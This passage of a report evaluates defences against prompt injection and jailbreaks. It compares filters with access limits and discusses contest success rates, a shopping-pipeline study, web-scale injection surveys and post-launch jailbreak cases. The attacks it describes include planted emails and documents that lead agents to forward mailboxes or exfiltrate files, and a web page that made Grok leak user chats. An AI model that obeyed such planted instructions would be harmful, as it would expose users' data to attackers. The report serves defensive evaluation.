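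The evidence that filters rarely interrupt legitimate tasks is weaker. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false positives in live traffic fell to a fifteenth of their former rate, but slightly more attacks got through. Across three models, each tested on 389 scenarios, attackers broke 17 scenarios under the new safeguards and 11 under the old ones. That looks like a good trade, but Anthropic gives no absolute false-positive rate. The rate could have fallen from 1.5% to 0.1%, or from 15% to 1%, which would still leave users with many interrupted tasks. Anthropic similarly defends the weaker coding result of Opus 4.8 as a better balance between robustness and false positives, without saying how many false positives there were.

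Filters help the shop much more when harm builds up with each successful attack than when the first success does all the damage. Suppose attackers send the shop 1,000 emails and succeed at the same rates per attempt as they do against Opus 4.8 in the browser. About 315 attacks work without filters and about five with them. If each success exposes one customer's order, the filters protect about 310 orders. But if a single success can forward the whole mailbox, and the attempts are independent, the filters lower the chance of losing the mailbox only from virtually 100% to 99%.

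A limit by design reduces the damage an attack can do. If the order tool returns only the logged-in customer's records, a hijacked assistant can't use it to fetch anybody else's, however the attacker phrases the request and however often they try. If the assistant has no tool for sending email, it can't forward the mailbox. These limits also raise no false alarms in the usual sense, but they do remove useful functions. An assistant that can't send email can't forward an invoice for a customer who asks.

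Limits can also fail if they are set in the wrong place. Days after Anthropic launched its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, researchers at PromptArmor showed that a planted document could make it send out a user's confidential files. The agent's sandbox restricted which addresses it could contact, but according to VentureBeat, the restriction still left a way to send data out. Human approval has a weakness too. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected that it isn't fair to expect ordinary users to watch for an agent's suspicious actions.

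Anthropic's injection tests compare results with filters on and off, but they include no such comparison for access limits. The case for limits rests mainly on reasoning about what a tool can do. That reasoning is strong for a tool as simple as an order lookup and weaker for an agent that runs code or operates a whole desktop. Limits are hardest to set for computer use, where the filters also helped least, because an agent with a mouse and keyboard can open almost anything on the machine.

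Some attacks remain possible within any limits that leave the assistant useful. A planted email can still make it give a customer the wrong return address or issue a refund within the permitted £50. Filters are the natural defence against these attacks. The shop should set the limits first, then run its attack library on the limited application with the filters off and on. Testers should be able to revise their attacks against both versions. If the filters make no difference, the shop can remove them and spare its customers the false alarms.

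## Do results from before release hold after release?

To answer this directly, a developer would have to measure the same product, with the same model and filters, against an attack library before release and against real attackers afterward. The second measurement would have to count the real attacks that failed as well as those that worked. None of the developers discussed so far has published both measurements for the same product.

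False alarms are fairly easy to measure after release because a team can read what its filter flagged. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its weapons filter on a month of live traffic without blocking anything. Recall, the share of attacks a filter catches, is much harder to measure. If a detector flags eight injections and misses two, the team's records show only the eight. Most of the public evidence is therefore indirect.

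### People attacking live models

The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports another round of Anthropic and Gray Swan's live injection contest, which used 11 new scenarios. The Claude models again ran without their product filters, while other companies' models ran in their public versions.

Attacks succeeded on 0.19% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 1.41% against its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The rate was 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the weakest model.

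Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. The rates therefore mainly measure how many attempts people needed to find a working attack, about 530 per success for Sonnet 5 and 32 for GPT-5.5. They don't show how often an attack works once somebody has found it. That repeat success rate matters more after release, when an attacker can send the same working email to thousands of people.

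Opus 4.8 was already on sale and also took part without safeguards, so its results can be set beside those from Anthropic's automated attacker:

| Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Automated attacker | Human contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% of attempts | 0.41% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 0.07% |

The contestants' success rate was about 17 times lower than the automated attacker's in coding and 100 times lower in computer use. People aren't necessarily weaker attackers, because the automated attacker had trained on the scenarios it attacked, and every repeat of a working attack counted as another success. But the gap shows that a laboratory success rate poorly predicts what live attackers will achieve.

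The average can also mislead a team choosing a model. Opus 4.8 tied with Sonnet 5 overall, but in scenarios like the shop's, where the model calls tools, 0.35% of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and none succeeded against Opus 4.8.

Anthropic calls the contest results a lower bound on how robust its deployed products are, because those products add filters. That is reasonable if the product resembles the contest scenarios. But a shop that connects the model to its own mailbox and order system gives attackers ways in that the contestants never had.

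### Attacks that never reach the model

Many tests place the malicious text directly in the model's context, but in a live product the search system has to find that text first. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes for a shopping assistant when a dishonest seller alters a product listing to get the assistant to recommend it.

Their assistant works in three stages. A search engine picks ten listings, a language model reorders them and keeps the top five, and the model then recommends three. Yin and colleagues altered listings that normally ranked tenth and would never get past the second stage unaltered. They ran each attack twice, once with the listing guaranteed a place among the ten and once without that guarantee, so the search engine could drop it. The table averages the results for two search engines, one that matches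 keywords and one that matches meaning.

| Attack | Found by the search engine | Among the top five | Recommended, place guaranteed | Recommended, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override text | 59% | 21% | 44% | 15% |
| Rewriting by a language model, review style | 92% | 61% | 55% | 47% |
| Rewriting by a language model, reasoning style | 95% | 68% | 50% | 54% |
| Rewriting by a language model, tree search | 88% | 43% | 57% | 40% |
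| Optimised strings of tokens (three methods) | 75% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Fixed override text succeeded about two thirds less often in the full pipeline, because the added text made the listing a worse match for the search. Testing without the search stage will therefore make the product look more vulnerable than it is if the attack library consists mostly of such text. The rewritten listings lost much less of their success, and one kind did slightly better in the full pipeline. Yin and colleagues also say that the optimised strings fail before they reach the final stage, but those attacks worked only about 2% of the time even with a guaranteed place.

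The study used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and listings with only a title and description. Real shopping sites also use ratings and sales, which a seller can't easily fake. But an attacker who knows the search stage exists can tailor text to it. The search stage may give the shop's mailbox little protection, since an attacker can send an email about a parcel and then ask the assistant about that same parcel.

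Yin and colleagues also tested guards on two mixtures of altered and clean listings. One had equal numbers of each, and the other had about nine clean listings for each altered one, as in the pipeline.

| Guard and measure | Equal mix | One altered in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, F1 on fixed override text | 95.6% | 93.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, F1 on the most successful attack | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, share of flags that were wrong (override text) | 39.9% | 89.5% |
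| Retrained Prompt Guard, average F1 | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Retrained Prompt Guard, share of flags that were wrong | 2.8% | 29.2% |

Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but it missed the attack that worked best. After Yin and colleagues retrained it on listings from 104 searches, it caught all seven kinds of attack, though not every example of each. The test listings came from other searches, but the attacks in them were apparently produced by the same seven methods, so the high score is little evidence that the retrained version would catch a new kind of attack.

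Yin and colleagues attribute the retrained guard's extra false alarms to the changed mixture, which explains most of the increase. But if the guard had flagged clean listings at the same rate in both tests, about 20% of its flags in the second test would have been wrong. The reported share was 29%, which implies that its false-positive rate also rose, from roughly 2.7% to 4.4%. If one document in a thousand were altered, as assumed for the shop, only about 2% of its flags would be right.

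### Claude Fable 5 after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

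The bounty result and the Amazon report are compatible because the jailbreak technique was narrow. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the same demonstration, so it classed the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers with access to the report could check it by running the same models.

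On June 30, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had been able to use the model for only about three days by then, so the statement adds little to the pre-launch result. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a separate jailbreak claim from the days after launch, which Anthropic rejected.

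Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, a figure that *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes to Anthropic. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

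The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on one technique that the developers already knew about when they trained it. This is good evidence that they fixed the reported problem, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect techniques nobody has reported yet. Most of the possible breaks that Trajectory Labs later found in Fable 5.1 relied on requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, and a classifier designed to detect June's technique would be unlikely to flag those.

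A team that repairs a filter should report at least three block rates: one for the reported attack, one for new wordings of the same technique, and one for techniques not used in the repair. Suppose the shop's retrained detector blocks 99% of copies of a reported email, 70% of rewordings, and 41% of attacks that use other techniques, compared with 40% of those other attacks before the repair. The repair has dealt with the email and partly with its technique, but has barely improved protection against other techniques.

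### Why are there so few recorded incidents?

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's August 2026 top ten on incident counts alone. The low count could mean that filters rarely fail after release, but it would also be low if there were few attacks, if victims didn't notice them or if nobody reported them. OWASP credits teams' efforts to prevent injection, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and Invicti goes further, taking the low count to mean that the defences are working.

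The web contains plenty of prompt injections, but most aren't very dangerous. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. The sites' own operators had planted 81% of them. Adding two other sources brought the total to about 15,300, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of these. Many are meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content or to identify bots, and about 1,500 are meant to manipulate reputations.

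Only 220 of the 12,075 were in comments and other posts by users, the closest equivalent to a stranger's email to the shop. The phrase search also misses injections with unusual wording and doesn't cover private mailboxes. Google also searched the public web for injections and, according to SecurityWeek, found a similar mixture of pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents and some malicious attacks. Both studies used the Common Crawl web archive, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had used separate sources.

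The number of serious attacks may be rising. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Ordinary companies also plant instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that, as an anti-abuse measure, the company sent agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions, and that it has said it will stop.

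Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials of web page summarisation. Smaller models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when they read plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Most of these attacks failed, but that may be due more to the models' own resistance or the crudeness of the injections than to the filters that teams have added. OWASP would need counts of blocked attempts, or a comparison of products with and without filters, to show that the filters were responsible.

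Missed injections are hard to notice after release because a successful one can leave the customer with a polite answer and no sign of trouble. In the earlier example, the shop's detector misses two injections a day and passes about 9,890 harmless outputs. An employee who reads 100 randomly chosen passed outputs every day would expect to find a missed injection about once in seven weeks.

OWASP's incident count may be low partly because of poor reporting. OWASP took its incidents from public vulnerability databases, which mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use. If somebody hijacks a shop's own assistant, there is no such product to list, and the shop has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Classification may lower the count further. An agent that obeys a planted email and deletes files could be counted under excessive agency rather than prompt injection. One security executive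 says in OWASP's announcement that excessive agency is where expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record.

Poor reporting is the best supported of these explanations, because it follows from how OWASP collected the data. The others probably contribute, but nobody has the figures to tell how much. The low count therefore doesn't show whether the shop's filters are working.

### Leaks from Grok and Copilot

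Two demonstrations in August 2026 show that well-known assistants can still leak data after release. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Adversa planted instructions in a web page. When xAI's assistant Grok summarised the page, it sent the user's chats and other personal information to an address the attacker controlled. Earlier that week, a similar attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

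The Grok leak still worked in August, although the researchers had reported it in June. The researchers believe that current guardrails fail to recognise such instructions, but SC Media doesn't identify the filters on either product. The case therefore shows that the whole product failed, but not whether a detector missed the text or never read it. These were also demonstrations that the researchers chose to publish, whereas a thief would have had no reason to publish an attack.

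### How findings return to the attack library

When the shop finds a successful injection, it should first save everything needed to repeat it: the email, the tool calls, the detector's scores, and the versions of the model, prompt and filters. The team can then replace any customer's details with invented ones and rerun the attack on a copy of the system, switching off one component at a time to see which failed. An email that the detector never received needs a different fix from one it scored just below the threshold.

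The team then adds the exact attack to the regression set, along with a few new versions that use the same technique. It should withhold some of those versions from whoever retrains the filter.

The same process occurs on a larger scale with Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, which was built from contest attacks. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic now uses it as its main benchmark for comparing models, in place of an older collection, because recent Claude models resisted nearly all of the old attacks. Contest attacks are tailored to the models that took part. Similarly, attacks from the shop's own incidents are the ones that beat its old filters, so they will tend to make any new filter look like an improvement.

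An attack's severity rating can change over time. In its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the attacker gains nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output is now level 0 because every scanner detects it.

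Harmless messages that the filter blocked belong in the library too, and preventing these false alarms may require more than a new threshold. Shire and Kim trained three detectors that all scored above 0.96 F1 on familiar data. No threshold kept false alarms on harmless text about security topics to 10% while holding F1 at 0.95 or more, because many of these texts scored as high as real attacks. Fixing this requires retraining the detector with similar harmless examples.

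The shop's incident records include only attacks that somebody noticed. To estimate what its detector misses, the shop can send its live system test emails that are addressed to invented customers and ask for something harmless, then count how many the detector flags. If the detector caught 80% of the same emails before release and catches 60% now, the live system differs from the test copy in some way, such as how it formats or shortens long threads. With 100 emails in each test, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.
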